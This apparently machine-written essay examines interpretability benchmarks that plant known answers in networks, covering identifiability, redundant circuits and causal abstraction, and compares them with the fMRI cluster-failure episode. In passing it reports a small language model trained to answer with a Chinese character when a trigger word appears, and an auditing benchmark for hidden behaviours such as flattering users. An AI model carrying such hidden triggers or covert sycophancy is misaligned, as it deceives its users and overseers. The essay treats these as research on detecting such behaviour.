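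This check largely closes the gap between data and model, but only for whole objects. A network might recognise the large box by one corner, and a method that highlighted only that corner would be right about the network.

Kim and colleagues also make a version of the lower-bound argument for SMERF. Scores fell further when they replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums. They took this as a sign that SMERF gives roughly "an optimistic upper bound" on how well a method would do in more complicated settings. That inference is reasonable for cluttered backgrounds, but it assumes that the other differences between SMERF and real tasks also make real tasks harder for a method.

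### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some disputes about the right answer would survive even if everyone knew exactly what the network had learned. Suppose a blood marker rises with a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so a patient's sex by itself says nothing about whether they are ill. A good model will use it anyway, to subtract the normal level from the marker:

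marker = disease signal + normal level for the patient's sex

disease signal = marker − normal level for the patient's sex

Statisticians call an input like sex a suppressor variable because it helps prediction only by cancelling noise. Should an attribution method mark it as important?

Wilming and colleagues argued in 2022 that an interpretability method should not mark a suppressor as important. A suppressor is an input that helps a model predict the answer but has no statistical association with it. On their definition, an input can be important only if it has such an association. If a method highlights a patient's sex when sex is only a suppressor, a doctor may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease. In their tests on simple linear models, several popular methods gave considerable weight to suppressors, which the team counted as an error.

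*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to more complex networks. Each image contained one or two Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background, and the shapes' pixels were the planted answer. Some images had smoothed noise, so neighbouring pixels resembled each other. Background pixels then carried information about the noise covering the shape, which made them suppressors. Most of the 16 methods scored worse on these images. When the shapes also moved and rotated, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of them.

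Clark and colleagues concluded that the methods struggle to tell suppressors from important pixels. But if a network does use the background to cancel noise, then a method that highlights the background is right about the network. The edge detector's success also casts doubt on the test. The detector, like PageRank, doesn't use the network, so a test it wins at least partly measures how well a method finds shapes in pictures.

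Both definitions are useful, because the doctor wants to know about the disease and someone debugging the model wants to know what the model relies on. Interpretability is concerned with the second question, and the planted answer in *XAI-TRIS* may be wrong on that question. Clark and colleagues partly anticipate this, accepting that a network may use only some of a shape's pixels and that their scores do not fully allow for it. They also mention a risk, which they consider far-fetched, that someone could reject a perfectly usable method because of a benchmark as strict as theirs.

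### Building the network by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *XAI-Units*. For most of their tests on tables of numbers, they wrote the network's weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it computed its output. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, which makes it possible to see the drawbacks of each choice.

The most revealing results come from a test in which one input can cancel another. The example given is a hospital model that usually treats a normal temperature as a good sign, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The figures below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

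| Attribution method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both work backwards through the network, did about three times as well on the trained networks as on the handcrafted ones. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour near one input, did better than both on the handcrafted networks but worse on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that their design is responsible. In the handcrafted network, a cancellation pushes the gradients to zero, which leaves integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with no signal to use. A trained network probably spreads the same calculation over many neurons.

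Here, making the network more natural made the task easier for some methods, contrary to the assumption behind the lower-bound argument. But the trained networks did not fit the data perfectly, so the planted answer may not describe them correctly.

Even with handwritten weights, the designers had to choose a convention for the correct scores. Say an input would add 3 to the output, but a second input cancels it. In Lee and colleagues' answer key, the first input scores 3 and the second −3. A method that gives both inputs 0 counts as wrong, even though its scores have the same total and its user could fairly say that the pair contributed nothing.

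Lee and colleagues also tested two versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they had trained to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The score reflects the share of importance a method assigns to that word. The best method, removing words one at a time and observing the output, scored 0.078 on the first version and a perfect 1.000 on the second, which had been trained much more aggressively to respond to the trigger. That training also damaged the second model, which solved 8 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50 per cent for the first version and the original model.

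So the same method can look nearly useless or flawless depending on how strongly the experimenter planted the behaviour in the model. But the five methods ranked in the same order on both versions. This gives some support to using planted tests to compare methods, although the evidence is limited to two versions of one small model with one trigger.

### What a narrow test can claim

Lee and colleagues compare their benchmark to unit tests in software engineering, each of which checks that one small part of a program does one specific thing. Such a test can be sound however artificial it is, as long as nobody claims it shows more than the one thing it checks. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the best attribution method.

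Lee and colleagues built a network in which some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so those inputs cannot affect the prediction and should receive no importance. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the popular software library Captum, gave them a great deal of importance, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a discrepancy between Captum's code and the original description of DeepLIFT. When they followed the original description, the error fell to zero. On ordinary trained networks, Captum's default version had an error of only 0.002, so a more realistic test could easily have missed the bug. Because the finding is about the code, it doesn't depend on whether the handcrafted network resembles a real one.

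Most users of interpretability methods want to know more than whether the code is correct. For them, the better reply is that designers can measure and vary the properties on which a benchmark and its target may differ. Kim and colleagues varied the complexity of the rule and the background, and Clark and colleagues varied the noise. In the earlier example, a designer could report recall separately for common and rare features instead of combining the two figures into 86 per cent. Anyone who thinks the target has a different mix of features could then recalculate the combined figure.

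Sometimes the target's mix can even be estimated. In the example, the method finds 95 common and 45 rare features in the target. If it reports no false ones, and if its recall for each kind is the same as on the benchmark, then dividing by recall gives the true totals:

95 ÷ 0.95 = 100 common features

45 ÷ 0.05 = 900 rare features

The researcher would learn that the method had found only 140 of 1,000 features, without ever having seen the full list. But this estimate is sensitive to the assumed recall. If the method's recall for rare features is really 2 per cent on the target, not 5 per cent, the 45 it found represent 2,250 rare features, not 900. The estimate still assumes that recall transfers from the planted test to the target, but that assumption is now much more specific. Researchers can test it by making planted rare features fainter or more entangled and measuring how much the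 5 per cent changes.

This reply works only for properties that somebody has thought to vary. The builders of the graph benchmarks could easily have given both classes the same average number of connections if they had noticed that it mattered.

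## The case that a network has no single true explanation to plant

When a graph network counts connections instead of recognising houses, the planted explanation is wrong, but a correct one still exists. A more radical objection is that a network may have several correct explanations. If two incompatible explanations pass every test researchers apply, a benchmark that accepts only one measures agreement with its builder's choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this objection most fully. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and ask whether their evidence could ever rule out the alternatives.

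### Identifiability

An unknown quantity is identifiable if the kind of observation available could, in principle, determine it. Suppose we want to know two numbers but can measure only their sum, which is 10. Measuring the sum more precisely or more often will never reveal the numbers. If we can also measure their difference, and it is 4, they must be 7 and 3. In interpretability, the unknown is an explanation of the network, and the observations are its activations and outputs, including how they change when an experimenter alters something inside it.

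*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates non-identifiability from three other ways an explanation can fail. One is estimation error, which includes differences between random seeds and failure to correct for the number of tests. A researcher who tests 1,000 activation patterns for correlation with sentiment, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, should expect about 50 to pass even if none is related to sentiment.

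Another is misspecification, where no explanation of the permitted form fits well. For example, the logical function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Explaining an XOR network as a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off gives the right output for at most three of the four input combinations.

What researchers measure can also differ from what they claim. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, but giving them the values they had taken on other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal, so the drop after zeroing them was not evidence that they stored facts about particular capitals, such as Paris.

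Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. Careful statistical work reduces estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks reveal many mismatches, but neither helps choose among those explanations.

This can happen because the permitted explanations are too flexible, which the paper calls underspecification. For example, a benchmark might plant two features, "dog" with direction **d** and "golden retriever" with direction **r**, at right angles and each with strength 1 whenever it is present. Since a retriever is always a dog, a text about a retriever produces **d** + **r**, and a text about any other dog produces **d**. A dictionary containing **d** and **r** reproduces both exactly, but so does one containing **d** and **d** + **r**. Sparse autoencoder training would favour the second, which needs only one direction for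 a retriever. But **d** + **r** has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the planted **r**, so the retriever would count as missed under the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues used.

Non-identifiability can also come from the network itself, if it contains several causes that would each produce the behaviour alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates it mainly with methods that intervene on a network, such as circuit discovery, and associates underspecification mainly with methods that only predict, such as SAEs. Researchers usually address underspecification by permitting fewer explanations, whereas overdetermination calls for more informative experiments.

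### A network with two sufficient parts

The paper's appendix works through a tiny overdetermined network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

| Components set to 0 | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Someone who removes only A sees no change and may conclude that A does nothing. The same goes for B. Removing both shows that the output depends on them.

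The standard way to test a circuit is to keep the proposed components and remove the rest. Here A alone, B alone, and the pair all pass. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but gives no reason to pick A over B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Suppose a benchmark builder planted A and did not notice that B had also learned to copy the input. A method that reports only A gets perfect precision and recall. One that reports only B gets zero for both, although its circuit reproduces the output just as well, and one that correctly reports both gets 50 per cent precision. A method that prunes components the way ACDC prunes connections would cut whichever it tested first and keep the other, so its score would be perfect or zero depending on the order.

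### Explanations as answers to queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the network. Three choices define the task: which queries matter and how much weight each has, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure the discrepancy between a surrogate's answer and the network's. The error of an explanation *e* is then

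L(*e*) = average over queries *q* of D( network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q* )

where D is the measure of discrepancy. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore.

In the two-component network, the admissible explanations are the four possible circuits. If the only query is "what is the output for a given X?", three of them have no error. Suppose we add four queries about what happens when we force A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1. The circuit containing only B implies that forcing A to 1 has no effect, but in the real network, forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 even when X is 0. For the table, we assume that X is 1 half the time and that all five queries have equal weight.

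| Proposed circuit | Error on the output query alone | Error on all five queries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The extra queries make the task identifiable, with the pair as its answer. When some explanation fits perfectly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. On this view, a network has no correct explanation in general, but once somebody fixes the three choices, there is a fact about which explanation is best.

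### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria pick out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They first ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. A neuron can allow several readings. For example, if it outputs 0 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is and 1 when both are, a cut-off at 0.25 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off at 0.75 makes it an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

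Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started with an algorithm and swapped values between inputs to search for places in the network that behaved like the algorithm's variables. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

They repeated the study with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

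These totals exaggerate the disagreement. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every match, and two of the four successful formulas use the same neurons with the labels reversed, so that one has "A and B" where the other has "not both A and B". Few people would call those rival mechanisms. But in the same list, "A or B" can be in either of two neurons, which is a real difference in where the computation happens.

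Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model learns far more tasks than these networks, so it may have less room for alternative explanations. But it is also far larger, which adds room for them, and nobody can count its circuits exhaustively.

### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily a search can find an algorithm that a network never learned. The paper studied causal abstraction, under which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

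The search uses an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. Some of those numbers stand for a variable in the algorithm. To test the map, the researchers swap those numbers between inputs and convert the list back into activations. The swap is similar to the activation swaps in InterpBench's training. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

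Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
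- The algorithm's steps can be matched, in order, to the network's layers.

The proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data, so the researchers also tried to train some. One test used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, in which a model must choose the correct one of two names. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names and so determined the choice. With a complex enough map, even models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the swaps, where guessing would score about 50.

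An untrained network can reach this score because its activations still carry information about the input, and each name has some activations that will produce it. A powerful map can compute the order of the names and set the activations to values that produce the desired answer, so the map implements the algorithm and the network contributes very little.

A further experiment weakens the result considerably. In the main test, the sentences were new, but the names had appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, while the trained model still reached perfect accuracy. The stricter test therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

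Restricting the search to linear maps also helps, since these came close to perfect accuracy only on fully trained models. But linear maps can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but feeds into nothing. A linear map can combine this idle neuron with the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping the combination then makes it look as if the model chooses "is" for men and "are" for women. They found similar false features in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

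### Redundancy in real systems

Brains, like the two-component network, have redundant parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a region of mouse cortex that prepares movements. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond.

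Yavuz looked for interchangeable neurons in three language models of one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. Giving 12 selected neurons the values they had on the first step alone usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the right one, "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. This shows that either subset can disrupt the right answer, which is a weaker finding than showing that either can produce it. Still, a benchmark that listed one subset as the only neurons responsible would wrongly penalise a method that found the other.

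Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that different circuits can perform the same computation. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models continuing repeated sequences, varied how common the words were, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in their connections, even between repeated runs on words of similar frequency. But circuits found with rare words generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

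To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two rules and confirmed that each rule relied on different components. The tests detected the difference in all six networks. The models that ACDC analyzed may therefore have had one mechanism that it described in many ways, in which case an answer key of exact connections would be too fine-grained.

### What defenders of planted answers can reply

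One reply is that builders can use training to remove the alternatives. Suppose the planted circuit is A. If the two-component network runs with X = 0 but B is given the value it would have if X were 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, although B is supposed to be irrelevant. Strict Interchange Intervention Training, the method behind InterpBench, penalises this change, so a network that passes cannot have a hidden duplicate of this kind. This is a good reply for InterpBench, though its circuits passed swap tests more convincingly than tests that set components to zero.

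Leaving out redundancy makes the benchmark less realistic. If language models have many redundant parts and the benchmark's networks have none, the benchmark can't show that a method handles redundancy badly. A builder could instead plant two components, each sufficient on its own, and list both in the answer key.

Realists reply that a network does compute in one definite way, even if researchers struggle to discover it. On their view, the toy network uses both A and B, and the output query was too weak to show it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction as an account of what it is for a system to implement a computation. They recognise that the account depends on which mappings between system and algorithm are allowed. Philosophers faced the same difficulty decades ago, when critics argued that loose enough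 mappings made claims about computation trivial. Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction, and the experiment with new names is a good example of this approach.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject realism, but it argues that a realist who wants to find the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. In the toy case, we knew which components to force and to what values. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would expose it. So even if there is one true algorithm, the realist may be unable to justify a particular answer key.

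### Naming the queries before scoring the answers

Some queries are identifiable, meaning they have a single correct answer, even in a large network. Two examples are how often the network answers a given set of questions correctly and how much its output changes when we alter a particular component in a particular way. Saying that the computation happens only in that component is a stronger claim, because another component might do the same job.

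A benchmark should therefore specify its query before it scores anything. For the two-component network, three reasonable queries have three different answers:

| Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which components change the output when removed alone? | None |
| What is the smallest circuit that reproduces the output? | A or B |
| Which components can change the output when given their value from another input? | A and B |

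For the query about the smallest circuit, a fair scoring rule would give full marks for either component. More generally, a benchmark could score an explanation by how well it predicts the results of a fixed set of interventions, instead of by how much it overlaps with a list of components. Two explanations that make the same correct predictions would then get the same score.

The choice of queries can still favour a particular method, so builders need to publish the queries and explain why they matter for the target. Dropping awkward queries cannot make a task identifiable, because at least as many explanations will fit the remaining queries.

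The objection is most serious for benchmarks whose planted answer is a circuit or a dictionary of features. It matters much less for AuditBench, where the question is whether a model has a certain hidden behaviour. A model trained to flatter its users has that behaviour even if several different circuits could explain it.

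## fMRI cluster tests: simulated noise and real noise

A method that does well on AuditBench may still do badly on deployed models, and interpretability is too young to have much of a record of how often this happens. Brain imaging has a longer record. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have used a family of statistical tests to decide which parts of a brain scan show real activity. These tests had low error rates on simulated noise. But when researchers ran them on hundreds of real scans with no task to detect, some versions falsely detected activity in at least half of the analyses.

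### From a scan to a cluster

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, often about three millimetres across, and measures them all every few seconds. In a typical experiment, a volunteer alternates between rest and a task such as tapping a finger. Software then tests whether each voxel's signal rises and falls with the task.

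A whole-brain analysis involves roughly 50,000 tests, one per voxel, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. At a threshold that noise alone passes once in 1,000 tests, about 50 voxels will look active in a brain that did not respond to the task.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues made this problem famous by scanning a dead salmon. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Several voxels in the salmon's brain cavity passed the one-in-1,000 threshold when the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, but none passed after a standard correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this scan.

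The salmon study exposed a common failure to correct for multiple comparisons. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) cites a sample of 241 fMRI papers, of which about 40 per cent did not report any correction. The salmon study gave no reason to doubt the corrections themselves, which later work called into question.

The familywise error rate is the chance that an analysis reports even one false positive anywhere in the brain, and a correction usually aims to keep it at 5 per cent. The simplest correction divides 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of 50,000 voxels would have to pass a threshold of one in a million. This is too strict and makes researchers miss many real effects, because neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so the tests are far from independent.

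Cluster inference is more sensitive because real activity tends to spread over neighbouring voxels. It has three steps:

1. Keep only the voxels that pass a first threshold, such as p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, where p is the chance that noise alone would produce a result at least as strong.
2. Join the surviving voxels that touch each other into clusters.
3. Report a cluster only if noise alone would produce one that large, anywhere in the brain, in at most 5 per cent of analyses.

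The user chooses the first threshold. More voxels pass at 0.01 than at 0.001, so the clusters are larger, and the size needed for significance should rise too. The test's accuracy therefore depends on its estimate of how large clusters of pure noise can get.

### What the tests assume about noise

Parametric tests estimate those sizes from a mathematical description of the noise. Silver, Montana and Nichols (2011), in *False positives in neuroimaging genetics using voxel-based morphometry data*, set out the basic relationship:

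average cluster size = expected number of voxels above the threshold ÷ expected number of clusters

With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of 0.01, noise should push about 500 voxels over the threshold. Smoother noise gathers those voxels into fewer, larger clusters. If the theory predicts 50 clusters but the real noise forms only 25, the average cluster has 20 voxels instead of the predicted 10, and the test will count ordinary clusters of noise as brain activity.

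SPM and FSL, two of the three most popular software packages, use formulas of this kind from random field theory, a branch of mathematics. The third, AFNI, simulates noise and counts the clusters. All three relied on the same two assumptions.

One assumption concerns the shape of the spatial correlation, meaning how quickly the similarity between two voxels' noise fades with the distance between them. The tests assume a Gaussian curve:

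correlation at distance *d* = exp( −*d*² / 2*s*² )

where *s* sets the width of the curve. For comparison with real scans, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson drew a curve with *s* = 5 millimetres. On that curve, the correlation is 0.61 at 5 millimetres, 0.14 at 10 and only 0.01 at 15. Under this assumption, noise in voxels a couple of centimetres apart is practically unrelated.

The other assumption is that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain. If it isn't, large clusters will appear by chance more often in the smoother regions.

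A permutation test needs neither assumption. To compare two groups of ten people, it shuffles the people between the groups thousands of times and records the largest cluster after each shuffle. A cluster in the real comparison is significant only if it is larger than the largest cluster in 95 per cent of the shuffles. The shuffled data contain the scans' own noise, so the test doesn't need a model of the noise's shape.

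### Approval on simulated noise

According to Eklund and colleagues, researchers had mainly validated fMRI statistics on simulated data, probably because real scans were so expensive. A common way to simulate a noise image is to give every voxel an independent random number and then blur the image with a Gaussian filter. The blurring makes neighbouring voxels similar, as they are in real scans. It also guarantees that the correlation has a Gaussian shape and, if the filter is the same everywhere, that the smoothness is equal across the image. Parametric cluster tests assume both of these properties, so a test that passes on such images has been checked only where its assumptions hold.

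AFNI's simulation also used noise blurred with a Gaussian filter, so testing AFNI on such noise could reveal a programming error but not that real noise has a different shape.

Silver and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison by running the same cluster tests on simulated and real images. The real images came from 181 people with mild cognitive impairment and were structural scans, which show the brain's anatomy instead of its activity. They tested whether each of 700 genetic variants was associated with the volume of grey matter anywhere in the brain. They chose variants that should have no such association, all from a chromosome with none of the four leading candidate genes for Alzheimer's disease. About 5 per cent of the variants should therefore have produced a significant cluster by chance.

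On real scans, the false positive rate was between 3.9 and 5.6 per cent with a first threshold of 0.001 and heavy smoothing. With more lenient thresholds or lighter smoothing, it was between 9.8 and 67.6 per cent. Yet on simulated images, the tests kept false positives under control across a wide range of conditions.

To check whether the high rates came from variants that really affect the brain, Silver and colleagues shuffled the genetic data among the participants ten times, which removes any real association. The results were broadly the same, so the high rates were false positives.

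Some of the simulated images combined three regions with different amounts of blurring, so they challenged the tests' assumption that smoothness is equal across the image. But the filter was Gaussian in every region, so the images still met the assumption that smoothness has a Gaussian shape. The simulation did not reveal the problem that appeared on the real scans.

This kind of overlap between a test and a method was widespread in fMRI research. *A Review of fMRI Simulation Studies* (Welvaert and Rosseel, 2014) examined 119 articles that used simulated scans to validate or compare analysis methods. Of these, 84 per cent used entirely artificial data, and the rest added artificial activity to real resting scans. About 60 per cent of the fully artificial studies generated their data from a model similar to the one they were validating, so the data completely met the method's assumptions.

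The noise was usually simple as well. Three-quarters of the fully artificial studies used only Gaussian noise, although real fMRI noise also comes from breathing, heartbeat and head movement. "Gaussian" here describes the spread of values at a single voxel, not how the correlation between voxels fades with distance. Most of the 119 articles reported no correlation in the noise, either over time or between voxels. Those that included spatial correlation typically created it by smoothing.

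The review shows that fMRI researchers often tested methods on data that suited those methods, but it does not measure how they validated cluster tests in particular. Welvaert and Rosseel left out studies that simulated only the final statistical maps, which is a common way to check such tests. Despite the problems they found, they wanted more simulation, provided that researchers modelled the known sources of noise and justified any simplification.

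### Three million analyses of resting brains

By the 2010s, laboratories had begun to share their scans, which made a large test on real data practical. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner, collected in Beijing, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Oulu (Finland). The researchers analysed the scans as if each person had been doing a task on a fixed timetable, such as ten seconds on and ten seconds off. Since nobody had done a task, there was no task effect for the software to find.

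They then drew random groups of people and ran two-sample tests, which check whether two groups respond differently to the task, and one-sample tests, which check whether a single group responds at all. They repeated each combination of settings 1,000 times and counted the analyses that reported at least one significant result. If a test works correctly, about 5 per cent of its analyses should do so. With 1,000 repeats, chance alone would rarely move the measured rate outside 3.6 to 6.4 per cent.

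They ran 3 million group analyses in all. Tests that examined each voxel separately were valid, with fewer false positives than the nominal 5 per cent. For cluster tests, *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post by Nichols's research group, NISOx, puts the false-positive rate at 50 per cent or more with a first threshold of 0.01. At 0.001 the rate was much lower and sometimes within the range expected by chance, but almost always above 5 per cent. The permutation test had a rate of about 5 per cent, except in some one-sample tests.

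The risk to a given study therefore depended heavily on its software and settings. The 2015 version of the work describes the differences between packages. It used data from 396 people at two of the sites and found rates of up to 60 per cent. The thresholds in the table come from a review of 484 published studies.

| Package | Most common first threshold among its users | False positives in cluster tests |
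|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 (about 70% of studies) | Far above 5% at 0.01, much closer at 0.001 |
| FSL, ordinary method | 0.01 (65%) | Far above 5% at 0.01, much closer at 0.001 |
| FSL, FLAME1 method | 0.01 (65%) | Often below 5% |
| AFNI | 0.005 (40%) | High even at 0.001 |

SPM and FSL use the same theory, but FSL's default threshold was 0.01 and SPM's was 0.001. Someone who accepted the defaults took a much larger risk with FSL's ordinary method than with SPM, probably without knowing it.

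Eklund and colleagues also tested a popular rule of thumb that accepts any cluster of ten or more voxels at a first threshold of 0.001. Nobody had worked out the rule's familywise error rate. In resting data, the rate was between 50 and 90 per cent for every tool except FLAME1.

### Where the noise departed from the assumptions

To find the cause, Eklund and colleagues measured how the correlation between voxels falls with distance. It was close to the Gaussian curve at short distances but clearly higher at longer ones. This long tail explains why the first threshold matters so much. A threshold of 0.001 leaves small clusters, whose voxels are close enough together that the Gaussian curve is nearly right, while a threshold of 0.01 leaves clusters wide enough for the tail to affect the result.

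The noise was also smoother in some parts of the brain than in others. False clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate, near the middle of the brain, where the noise was especially smooth, and least common in white matter.

AFNI also tended to estimate a lower smoothness than the other packages, and its simulation contained a programming error that had gone unnoticed for 15 years. Because of the error, blurring made the simulated noise too weak near the edges of the image, so large clusters appeared too rarely. Correcting this raised the required cluster size by 15 per cent in one example. AFNI's developers fixed the error in May 2015, while Eklund and colleagues were preparing their paper.

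Simulating more images blurred with a Gaussian filter would have given a more precise estimate of the same reassuring error rate, but it would not have exposed the long tail. Similarly, if the generator of a neural network benchmark builds in a method's assumption, someone has to examine the target network to check whether that assumption holds there.

Once researchers have measured the real noise, they can improve the simulation. AFNI's developers added an option that simulates noise with a long tail, and *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested it. In one-sample tests on the Beijing scans, all the parametric approaches still performed poorly, even at the strict threshold. The option replaced the Gaussian curve but still assumed equal smoothness.

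### Objections to the resting-state test

*Cluster failure* drew several replies. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the theory behind SPM, which Friston had helped to develop. They pointed out that the formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only for high first thresholds. They argued that the failure at 0.01 was well known and that the new results supported the theory, because users had applied it outside its range. They repeated the two-sample test on the Beijing scans at a threshold of 0.001 and got acceptable error rates.

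This is a fair defence of SPM's usual setting, but a less convincing explanation of the errors at low thresholds. Silver and colleagues ran equivalent tests on simulated and real images, and the large errors appeared only on the real ones. If a low threshold were enough to cause these errors, they should have appeared on the simulated images too. More likely, a low threshold makes the test sensitive to differences between real and Gaussian noise.

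Flandin and Friston's reassuring result also depended on their choice of voxel size. Before comparing people, the software fits every brain to a common template and recalculates the image on a new grid of voxels. Eklund and colleagues had used the default voxel size of two millimetres, while Flandin and Friston used three, which is closer to that of the original scans. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, tried several grids on 47 resting scans with made-up tasks. A finer grid adds no information, but in every scan the false clusters became more significant as the grid became finer. On average, a selected cluster's p-value fell to less than half its original value.

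Mueller and colleagues thought it was unclear which grid was valid, and worried that researchers might refine theirs until a result became significant. Simulations that start with a finished statistical map skip the choice of grid, so they can't show its effect. Eklund and colleagues had run each package's whole recommended procedure on real scans, so their test included such choices.

Scott Slotnick argued that resting-brain scans are unsuitable for a null test because a brain at rest is still active. He also objected that some of the pretend tasks were unlike real experiments. Flandin and Friston objected to the one-sample tests because every person had the same pretend timetable. Anything that happened at the same moments in everyone's scan, such as the scanner settling down after it starts, would look like a response to the task, and a test that reported it would be detecting something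 real.

The complaint does not apply to the two-sample tests. Two groups drawn at random from the same healthy population have no true difference between them, however active their brains are. The permutation test confirmed this by giving the expected 5 per cent on the same scans. The long tail also appears in scans of phantoms, the inanimate objects technicians use to test scanners, so resting thoughts are not its only cause.

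For the one-sample tests, Eklund and colleagues responded by designing two more realistic timetables, each with two pretend tasks and longer rests, and testing for a difference between the tasks. One timetable was the same for everyone. The other put the events in a different random order for each person, so that no shared moment could line up with the task. Neither timetable reduced the false positives, and if anything the randomised one slightly increased them. The scanner's settling down did not cause them, because the shared data already left out the first five measurements of every scan.

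Eklund and colleagues also reanalysed four sets of scans from people doing tasks, such as judging rhymes, and the results suggested that the problem was not confined to resting scans. One cluster had a p-value of 0.018 with FSL's ordinary method and 0.249 with the permutation test, so it was significant only with FSL's method. Nobody knows whether that cluster was real, but the difference is in the same direction as in the resting scans.

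### How many studies were affected

The original paper's wording cast doubt on a large, unspecified share of all fMRI research. The researchers asked the journal, PNAS, to publish a correction. According to NISOx, PNAS at first refused, saying the correction concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

In 2018, Eklund and colleagues estimated that roughly 2,500 of 23,000 published fMRI studies, a little over 10 per cent, had used a parametric cluster test with the most troublesome threshold, 0.01.

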